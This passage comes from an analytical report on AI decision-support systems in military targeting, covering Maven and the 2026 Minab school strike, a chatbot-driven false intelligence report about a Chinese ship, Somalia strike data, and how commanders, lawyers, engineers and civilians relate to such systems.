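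Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the law for strikes that rely on target-recommendation systems. Courts could presume a strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or the rules could permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value target" would be hard to define, and that an armed group might respond by placing more of its fighters among civilians.

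## Reports on American systems in the Iran war and in Somalia

The Israeli officers mostly described approving a list they had little time or permission to question. In the American cases that came to light in 2026, the reported errors began before anyone looked at a recommendation. A military database still listed an Iranian school as part of a naval base, and a chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo. The evidence on Iran comes largely from unnamed officials who described an unpublished inquiry to journalists. For Somalia, a monitoring group compared civilian deaths before and after American forces began using AI there.

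### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* explains that the project uses computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to find targets in satellite imagery, video and radar data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and that the American software company Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows the detections and other information, including text, on one display.

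Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how staff use the system to plan a strike. They click, drag and drop within a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The system can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, taking into account fuel and munitions. Albergotti compares it to a food delivery app that recommends dishes the customer will probably like.

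Reports differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude does inside Maven. Albergotti writes that it quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, and that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The difference matters because a faulty summary could mislead someone assessing a site, while a faulty suggestion could put the wrong site on the target list. Albergotti is more specific about the model's task, and The Decoder may have credited Claude with the output of Maven as a whole. Neither account connects Claude to the school.

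Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This makes Maven a decision-support system. In 2026, the deputy secretary of defense decided to make it a program of record, which secures it a permanent place across the military.

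### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), as Livingstone reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

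The building had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The research group Forensic Architecture told Democracy Now! that the building had been a school for over a decade, and it dates the visible signs of this to October 2015. The American database did not record that the building was a school, although the school had a public website, which Reuters described in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a story carried by The Business Standard.

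Airwars (2026), a British group that monitors civilian harm, has collected accounts from survivors and families. When school staff heard that war had begun, they started sending the children home. Many parents of the dead said the strike came within 30 minutes of the first notice that the school was closing. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal and a teacher moved a group of students to the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second missile hit that area too.

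Published death tolls range from 156 to 182.

| Source | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Iranian state media, early reports** | 168 people, or 168 children and 14 teachers | Varies between news reports that cite state media |
| **Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026** | 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers | Investigation after early counts; includes a six-month-old fetus |
| **UN communication, July 2026** | At least 168 | Information received, not a final count |
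| **UN fact-finding mission** | 157, including 123 children | The mission's own inquiry |
| **Airwars, October 2026** | At least 157, including 123 children | Names of all 157 |

The lower figures have better support. An Iranian official said that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, and the prosecutor explicitly replaced the figure of 168 with 156. Airwars, which had earlier confirmed 152 deaths, looks for independent sources before it accepts names from a government. The count of 168 children and 14 teachers, 182 in all, may come from someone mistaking the early total of 168 for the number of children.

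### The 2019 note and the target database

The United States still classified the building as military because of two failures, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. Other staff then reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

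The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

Old entries become a serious problem on a long list. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the sites on a list pass into civilian use each year and nobody updates the list. After ten years, about 96 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong. Someone who only reread the entries would find none of these mistakes, because the text would not have changed since it was correct. This would explain how several reviews could all miss a school.

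Old imagery may explain less of the error than news reports suggest. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence and the separate entrance had been there for years, and an image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If these dates are right, staff had a picture of a school and either did not look at it closely or did not question its label.

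Target vetting should catch such a mistake, but American doctrine makes it optional. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it also started formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a new campaign. That describes normal practice and is not evidence that vetting took place in this case.

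Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said people would normally check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which gave them another chance to find the error. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images and find changes. Nobody has established whether anyone asked. The procedure as described has a weakness, because the software that is good at spotting changes runs only after a person becomes suspicious.

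Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people to fill these jobs in 2017. If a system produced target lists faster, they would have gone to a profession that was already short of people to check them.

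### Press accounts of the Pentagon inquiry

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public knows it only through leaks. The main accounts came out over about seven months and emphasise different causes.

| Outlet | Main claims |
|---|---|
| **New York Times, March** | The United States was at fault, and outdated data may have been the cause. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. |
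| **Los Angeles Times** | The 2019 note never reached the target database, and later reviews did not correct the entry. |
| **CNN, July** | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date. |
| **Bloomberg, September** | Old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. |

People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that it had not yet established why the military used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes officials blaming "human error in wartime". The Washington Post's sources also pointed to an intelligence error on the target list, in a report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

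Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings, which came from people involved in the internal review. Military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists took minutes, down from hours in earlier conflicts.

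The newsletter writer Micah Erfan (2026) adds details from the same investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. He reports that some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. His headline overstates the case, since the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI and, by his own account, the investigators described three failures that compounded one another.

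One of the three was a shortage of people to look for civilians. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. If each review took half an hour, ten people could have reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets in about 50 working hours, while one person would have needed around three months of full-time work. The old team might still have missed the school, but it could have reviewed the whole list before the war.

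The March and September accounts could both be true if software had no part in creating the wrong record but people relied on software to catch the error. Albergotti's sources thought the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, while the Arms Control Association describes an AI-generated list. These descriptions would also both be true if Maven drew its recommendation from the old record.

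The accounts are not fully independent either. The Los Angeles Times story includes a reply to Bloomberg from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the target database, so the two outlets may share reporting. Many of the people involved also have a reason to prefer one explanation. Commanders look better if the database or the software was at fault, and Palantir looks better if the problem was in the data. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

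### Wrong data and misread outputs

A person can read an AI system's output correctly and still attack the wrong place if the data behind it are wrong. This could have happened at Minab, which is often cited as a case of people trusting AI too much. If Maven labelled the site "IRGC facility", it accurately reproduced the military's record. The label would have meant only that the database listed the site that way, so a user who thought somebody had recently confirmed the listing would have misread it.

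Bloomberg's most specific claim about overreliance is that staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Staff who believed this would have taken the absence of a flag as a sign that the intelligence was sound, which is an omission error caused by a mistaken belief about what the software checks. The claim is plausible but hard to assess, because the public does not know how many people held this belief or whether any of them approved the site. Someone who had approved a wrong target would also have a motive to say that they had expected the software to catch the mistake.

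CNN's report, carried on the website of the television station KEYT, points to a different failure. Three sources said that the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets contained alerts that intelligence was out of date, and that senior commanders ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Commanders who knowingly bypass a warning have understood the output and decided to accept the risk, much as Israeli commanders reportedly accepted a known error rate.

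If the platform was already issuing alerts, it is hard to see how staff could have expected a flag that never came. The alerts may have appeared in a database that Maven's users did not have open, or senior commanders may have seen them while junior staff did not. They may also have been general warnings that many records were old, which users could ignore without thinking about Minab in particular. The inquiry could settle this by stating what was on each person's screen.

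| Failure | Reported evidence | Change that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| **The record was wrong** | The 2019 note sat in a tool without a link to the target database | Connect the tools and give someone the job of acting on corrections |
| **Users misread silence** | Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Tell users exactly what the software checks |
| **Commanders bypassed a warning** | CNN's three sources | Block old entries until someone verifies them again |
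| **Nobody looked for civilians** | Central Command had one civilian-harm specialist left | Restore the staff and involve them before a target enters the plan |

CNN's account weakens the case for relying on screens that show the age of data. If it is right, users already had such a warning, but no rule or commander made them act on it. Training in how to read outputs would also do less to prevent this failure than any other.

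Minab does not provide an error rate for Maven or its users, because it is one known mistake among more than 1,000 targets and nobody has published a count of other sites that turned out to be civilian. It also does not show how people would have done without the software. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, since an internet search could have found the school. But that depends on whether anyone had set up the software to look for that kind of mistake. An AI-assisted system did process the site, and by Bloomberg's account it recommended an attack.

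### Central Command's position and the changes to Maven

As of June 2026, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm at Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon has otherwise said the matter is under investigation. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's questions about CNN's report.

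An American official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the site of the school. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the findings until after the November midterm elections. A UN fact-finding mission has concluded that there are reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment and not a finding of the inquiry.

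Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

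Public information is probably the most useful of these additions, because it is independent of the military's records and would have included the school's website. The Los Angeles Times mentions a similar idea, an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps that would send anomalies to a person for review. Human review would still matter, because an enemy could list a real base online as a school.

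Staff can also misread the absence of one of the new flags. Before the changes, staff who expected Maven to detect stale intelligence were wrong. Maven now detects some, so an entry without a flag will look safer than before, but no published test shows how many mistakes the software catches.

Maven still cannot correct the official database, so any anomaly it finds has to reach the database through a person. That step failed after the analyst wrote the note in 2019.

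### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported the episode on 18 September 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and Schuler (2026) summarises the story in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

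An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

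The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Unlike an answer in a chat window, a report in the usual format looks as if people have already checked it. The officers who received the report had not seen the chatbot's original answer, and nothing in the report's wording or layout showed how weak the evidence was. An uncertain reading also gained authority on the Vincennes, but there it took several people repeating it aloud to one another.

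It was unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). A former senior official said internal government tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. The accounts do not give the analyst's question or the chatbot's exact answer. They also do not establish whether the answer listed sources or expressed doubt, whether the analyst compared it with the manifest, or whether the finished report disclosed that AI had helped write it.

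Without those details, nobody can tell whether this was automation bias. If the chatbot gave a confident answer and the manifest plainly contradicted it, the analyst relied on the chatbot far too much. If the manifest was ambiguous, or the chatbot had access to intercepts that the analyst could not open, the answer may have been difficult to check. A unit that expected analysts to produce reports this way would share the responsibility. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how large the mistake was. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the information about the ship, did not respond to CNN.

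At the school in Minab, the software apparently passed on a wrong record unchanged, while in the ship's case the software apparently produced a wrong conclusion from records that may have been accurate. Updating databases would help with the first problem but not the second, which requires someone to compare the conclusion with its sources.

Officials did eventually make that comparison, and it worked. It is unclear from the accounts what prompted them. Perhaps boarding a Chinese ship was such a serious step that somebody wanted to see the evidence. If so, the same check would be much less likely for one site among 1,000 on the first day of a war. CNN also reported that military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output, so a check of this kind depends on the people who happen to be involved.

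### Early use of Maven in Somalia

American special forces began using Maven's computer vision at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, author of a 2026 book about the project. In November 2026, Airwars published an analysis by Namir Shabibi comparing the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. The Intercept also published the analysis, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

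The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the analysis, except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Strikes attributed to US forces** | 64 | 153 |
| **Minimum civilian deaths** | 25 | 79 |
| **Civilian deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |
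| **Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which is 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher average number of deaths per strike.

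The increase in harm per strike could be due to chance. The last row of the table corresponds to roughly 9 of 64 strikes before Maven and 32 of 153 after it. Treating each strike as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −4 to +18 percentage points. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single strike can kill many people.

The rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Before Maven arrived in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. The Intercept (2025) had earlier linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the looser rules without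 mentioning AI.

Some evidence suggests that strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. The War Horse, a military news site that also used Airwars data, counted 19 strikes in 2016. If both counts use the same definition, around 45 of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place in 2017. Strikes would then have more than doubled from 2016 to 2017. They would have risen by a further 70%, to an average of about 76 a year, once Maven was in use. The later rise could be due to Maven, the full effect of the new rules or a decision to fight harder.

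Researchers could separate these causes better by comparing three periods: before the rules changed, between that change and Maven's arrival in December 2017, and after Maven arrived. Airwars has the dates to do this in its public database, which The Intercept (2020) described as covering every known American air and ground action in Somalia since 2007. The middle period would be short, but it is the only one with the new rules and without Maven. Nobody outside the military could tell which of the later strikes used Maven, though, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The Intercept acknowledges that establishing AI's role from a large enough sample is "nigh impossible".

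The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars relies heavily on local reports and uses the minimum figure from each, so its totals could rise if reporting improved. The military's own numbers can't replace these estimates. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the campaign has killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, and American forces have confirmed five of those deaths.

Shabibi mainly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this conclusion and are a fair answer to advocates who claim that it did. They do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, although the headline in The Intercept could lead readers to think it did. If Maven did make individual strikes slightly safer, looser rules could easily have hidden the effect.

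Manson reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, which was not new terrain for the models because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. The figures also do not distinguish between missing real objects and reporting objects that were not there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, which suggests that the military tolerated more mistakes there while it learned to use the system.

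Outsiders will find it even harder to study later versions. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year by 3 December 2026. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

Strike totals also don't measure how people interpreted Maven's detections. One of the few accounts of this comes from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm.

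Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show who was inside or why they were driving past, so somebody had to infer that they were a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so the public does not know what the commander had learned about the vehicle before ordering the attack.

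## Interviews and exercises with people beyond the operator

The commander who called in the attack on Barakat's vehicle relied on what others told him about a detection, and Barakat had no way to tell anyone that he was driving home from an olive press. Interviews and exercises give some evidence of how people encounter a system when they never use its interface.

| Group | What it sees | What it can change | What it usually cannot know |
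|---|---|---|---|
| **Commanders** | A few proposed options | Whether, when and how to attack | What the software or the staff left out |
| **Legal advisers** | A proposed attack and an estimate of civilian harm | The advice the commander receives | How the software produced the estimate |
| **Engineers** | Data, test results and settings | Models, thresholds and defaults | What is happening at a particular site |
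| **Civilians near a target** | At most a warning | Sometimes their own movements | Whether software has listed them or their building |
| **Friendly aircrews** | Their own instruments | Their route and their transponder | How another unit's screen labels them |

### Options that never reach the commander

In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues that software can take a decision away from commanders without their noticing. He imagines a commander looking at a screen full of buildings and heat signatures while aircraft have minutes of fuel left. The software highlights one building, and the commander can now only approve or refuse that choice.

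Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. In the triage trap, the software removes the alternatives before the commander sees them. For example, it might calculate a 50% chance that a truck is carrying rockets, a 30% chance that it is carrying water and a 20% chance that it is carrying furniture. If it displays only "rockets", the commander doesn't learn that the label is as likely to be wrong as right, or that someone should look for water tanks.

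The distinction is less sharp than Talbert suggests, because a commander who assumes that a short list is complete is also relying on the software too much. But it matters for the remedy, because scepticism can help a commander reject a bad option on the screen without revealing which options are missing. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty, even if this takes longer. The drone and aircraft experiments could not have revealed the trap, because participants always knew both possible answers.

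Talbert's most concrete evidence comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was watching hotel cameras and missed an opponent who left by a side exit, head lowered and lightly disguised. The system gave that camera low priority and promoted stronger matches elsewhere. After another sensor suggested that the opponent had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised their uneven walk. The analyst could correct the miss because the footage still existed and the other sensor had given a reason to check it. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration, not as proof of his argument.

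*Techno-legal tinkering in war* (Klonowska, 2026), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners, examines dashboards at Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that works with unmanned vessels and AI. Promoters of the dashboards promised a "single pane of glass", meaning one display that combines many streams of data. The dashboards relied on interdependent systems from many private companies, and Klonowska concludes that such dashboards influence what users consider worth their attention. Staff officers have always discarded options before briefing a commander, but the commander can ask them what they left out. Getting that answer from layers of software may be much harder.

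Talbert also proposes safeguards for approving strikes. Where staffing allows, the person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the strike, and the decision-maker should state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because people will tend to approve if questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one. He admits that these steps take time and staff, and that people under pressure may treat them as a formality.

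More human involvement is not always safer. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, who also worked on the West Point study, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers. They keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. But engineers can test the launch computer against a known best result, and there is no such standard for a commander's decision to strike a building. Talbert would also relax his safeguards for missile defence, where people may be too slow, so he and Kahn disagree less than the titles of their work suggest.

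### Legal advisers and estimates of civilian harm

A legal adviser helps the commander judge whether an attack is proportionate. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so even if software estimates that a strike will kill four civilians, no formula converts the destruction of a radar into a permissible number of deaths.

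Dorsey and Bo argue, based on the reported Israeli use of decision-support systems since October 2023, that the software now does central parts of targeting, including identifying, selecting and nominating targets. People may then have little or no meaningful part in decisions that matter legally. An adviser who joins at the end may be able to challenge the estimate of harm but not why the target was nominated.

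*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article by Dorsey, goes further and warns that people who rely too much on computer models will replace judgement about context with calculation, and may come to regard civilian harm as normal. A number can have this effect even if nobody intends it. American forces used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a higher level. The value determined who could approve a strike and had no bearing on whether the strike was lawful. But an adviser who saw an estimate of four deaths under a limit of ten could easily feel that the legal question was settled.

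A single number can also leave out facts the adviser needs. Suppose software estimates four civilian deaths for each of two strikes. In the first, four people live in the target house and are almost certainly at home. In the second, there is an 80% chance that a hall is empty and a 20% chance that 20 people are inside, which averages four. Watching the hall for ten minutes could show whether anyone is there, and the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions of this kind. An adviser who sees only "4" cannot tell that such an easy precaution is available for the second strike.

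Numbers can also improve legal advice. Klonowska notes that AI analysis of an attack's indirect consequences can expand what people consider reasonable to take into account, which might include the patients who depend on a power station. Investigators can also check a written estimate against the actual deaths, which they cannot do with a commander's private impression. The case against quantification is therefore more persuasive as an objection to showing a single total without its range, omissions or assumptions. It is still a legal argument, but researchers could test it by giving two groups of advisers the same proposed strike, one with a number and one with a description of who is probably there.

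Lawyers may also misread confidence scores. Klonowska told the Asser Institute (2025), a Dutch centre for international law, that "confidence" in law might mean near-certainty that a target is lawful, which is not what a machine-learning score measures.

### Settings that engineers choose

Engineers influence every later decision through the data they select and the model they design. Klonowska reports that armed forces struggle to interpret confidence scores, which often frustrate users, and that some forces have tried setting score thresholds in advance so that users reject the system less often. An operator may not know that such a threshold exists.

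The effect of a threshold depends on what it hides. Suppose that a drone's software marks people near a target. It makes 100 detections with a score of 90% and 100 with a score of 60%, and the scores are calibrated, so 150 of the 200 marks are real people. If an engineer hides everything below 80%, the display shows 100 marks, of which 90 are correct. Its accuracy has risen from 75% to 90%, but 60 real people have disappeared from the screen. The same threshold would protect people if it applied to proposed targets, because it would remove the weakest candidates. (The numbers are invented.)

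Settings also change during a war. Klonowska uses the word "tinkering" for the constant modification and retraining of models, and her thesis describes software engineers who adjust systems at the front. She told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that this work is necessary but creates more uncertainty, because a small change in the code can have large consequences and armed forces usually cannot test the updated system adequately. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent trials without an error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They would have to run 300 new trials every night if engineers changed the model that often.

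Somebody has to explain these changes to the people who use the system. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call the people who link developers with users "integrators", and argue that researchers often neglect them. Integrators need a deep understanding of both groups. The article concerns decisions to go to war, but a targeting cell also needs integrators, because an engineer may not realise that a new default setting matters to a legal adviser.

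Interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. They are useful here because accident reports and laboratory experiments would not normally show why someone chose a threshold. Klonowska also told the Asser Institute that states run "trust calibration" projects to minimise rejection by users. If so, these projects address only half of calibration, because a well-calibrated user also rejects the system when it is wrong.

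### Operators as handlers

One response to this uncertainty is to give operators much more experience with the system before they use it. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI should see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but learns from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more for trust than a technical explanation does.

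The proposal gives handlers a role throughout a system's life. They would be present while engineers train the system, learn about its data and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when it is safe to "take off the leash" and would halt a strike that seemed too dangerous to civilians. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have some say in retraining. They would also bear responsibility for what the system does, which Wood thinks would prevent disputes about who is to blame.

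Wood acknowledges that AI differs from a dog in several ways. A dog's mistake usually has causes specific to the moment, such as fear, while an AI's may come from bad data and recur on every networked weapon running the same software. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing handlers with a program that can move between vehicles, so they can accept losing a vehicle.

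Klonowska's findings suggest a more serious objection, which is that engineers may change an AI model overnight, while a dog stays much the same from one day to the next. The handler's instincts would then apply to an earlier version, and could make the handler more confident than someone who had never seen the system. Wood's plan to involve handlers in retraining would help with a robot that belongs to one unit, but it would be hard to apply to targeting software that thousands of people use and a company updates centrally.

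People also need feedback to develop instincts, and a targeting analyst may never get any, whereas a dog handler gets it immediately. Making the analyst responsible for the outcome would identify someone to blame, but it wouldn't give the analyst the experience that the proposal depends on.

### The UN's regional exercises

Handlers, commanders and lawyers may want different amounts of control at different moments. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) explored this in six regional table-top exercises between September 2020 and June 2021, with 198 experts from 75 countries. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes the method and results.

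The experts considered four scenarios in a land war between two states. The scenarios differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were inside it, whether its location was known, and how much risk civilians faced. For each step of an attack, they chose one of four arrangements: full direct control, a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or a human off the loop, who neither approves nor supervises. Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was desirable, and legal experts what was permissible.

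| Step | Task | What the experts preferred |
|---|---|---|
| **Find, fix and track** | Locate the target, identify it and follow it | The most autonomy. Legal experts wanted a human in the loop where civilians were at higher risk, while the others leaned towards on or off the loop |
| **Target** | Make final checks of risk and law | Where civilians were at higher risk, legal experts leaned towards full direct control, while the others also accepted a human in the loop |
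| **Engage** | Release the weapon, or call off the attack | The strictest control in most scenarios. Views split almost evenly across all four options if the location was known and civilians were at little or no risk |
| **Assess** | Judge the effect and decide whether to attack again | The widest disagreement. Technical and legal experts were more cautious than military experts |

Few participants chose full direct control or full autonomy for every step. The differences between professions are hard to interpret because each profession answered a different question. For example, an engineer who calls autonomous tracking feasible does not contradict a lawyer who considers it impermissible. Military experts disagreed among themselves about weapons that work without a communication link. Some saw this as an important advantage, while others worried that a commander could not follow the weapon's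 behaviour or intervene.

The preference for autonomy in the early steps could lead to Talbert's triage trap. If software finds and tracks targets by itself, the person who makes the final checks sees only what the software found. The experts recognised part of this problem, since they thought the right amount of autonomy at one step depends on the steps before and after it. But the exercises excluded decision-support software for planning, so they did not cover target lists or recommendations.

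Persi Paoli and colleagues intended the scores to start discussion, not to serve as statistics. Participants also chose a form of control without having to exercise it. An expert can sensibly prefer a human on the loop, but the exercise does not show whether that human would notice a mistake in time. Some participants argued that armed forces have no incentive to deploy a weapon they do not understand. Klonowska describes systems that enter use before proper testing, which gives reason to doubt that incentives are enough to prevent this.

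Later consultations focused on law rather than control. Officials and scholars met in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore between November 2024 and February 2025 and worked through further scenarios. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (Afina, 2025) reports that they agreed legal reviews were important and wanted concrete measures. They disagreed about whether lethal autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful, and whether to clarify existing law or create new law. In July 2026 UNIDIR published 43 scenarios set on land, at sea and in the air for states to use in their own exercises. According to its announcement, *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), the collection includes legal questions for states to answer themselves.

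### How civilians and friendly forces can reach the screen

The experts in the 2020–21 exercises included people from Ukraine, Lebanon, Palestine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They took part as technical, military or legal specialists, not as civilians whom a system might misidentify. A few channels can carry information from civilians and friendly forces to an operator.

| Channel | How it could reach the operator's screen | How it can fail |
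|---|---|---|
| **No-strike list** | A marker on the map, or a block on targets near a protected site | The site is missing, or a correction never reaches the list, like the unseen note about the school in Minab |
| **Warning to civilians** | The time of the warning, beside new evidence of who has left | People do not receive it or cannot leave |
| **Identification signal** | A "friendly" or "protected" label | The equipment breaks, as on the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down, or the software does not recognise the signal |
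| **Casualty report** | A note beside later targets that rest on the same kind of evidence | The report comes too late for the first victims, or nobody links it to a strike |

A no-strike list identifies places that forces should not attack, such as hospitals. Aid organisations can supply their coordinates, but they have to trust the army that receives the coordinates. An entry protects a building only if the targeting software checks the current list, and it doesn't protect staff who have left the building by car. Operators also need to know that a blank space on the map may contain a site that nobody has registered.

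Warnings mostly carry information from the armed force to civilians, but the force also needs information from civilians. If people stay after a warning, software or an analyst may treat this as evidence that they are fighters, even though they may be ill, caring for a relative or unaware of the warning. A telephone line could let residents report that they are still inside, and the software could show their reports beside the target. Because an enemy could make false calls, a report should prompt a fresh check rather than automatically cancel the attack.

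Identification signals are faster, but they depend on equipment and on a system that can recognise them. When an aircraft's transponder sends no reply, alerting the pilot in the cockpit matters as much as giving the battery's crew a better label. On the ground, a camera may record a white flag or a red cross, but the operator will not see a "protected" label unless engineers have trained the software to recognise these signs. Showing the original image would give the operator a chance to notice what the software missed.

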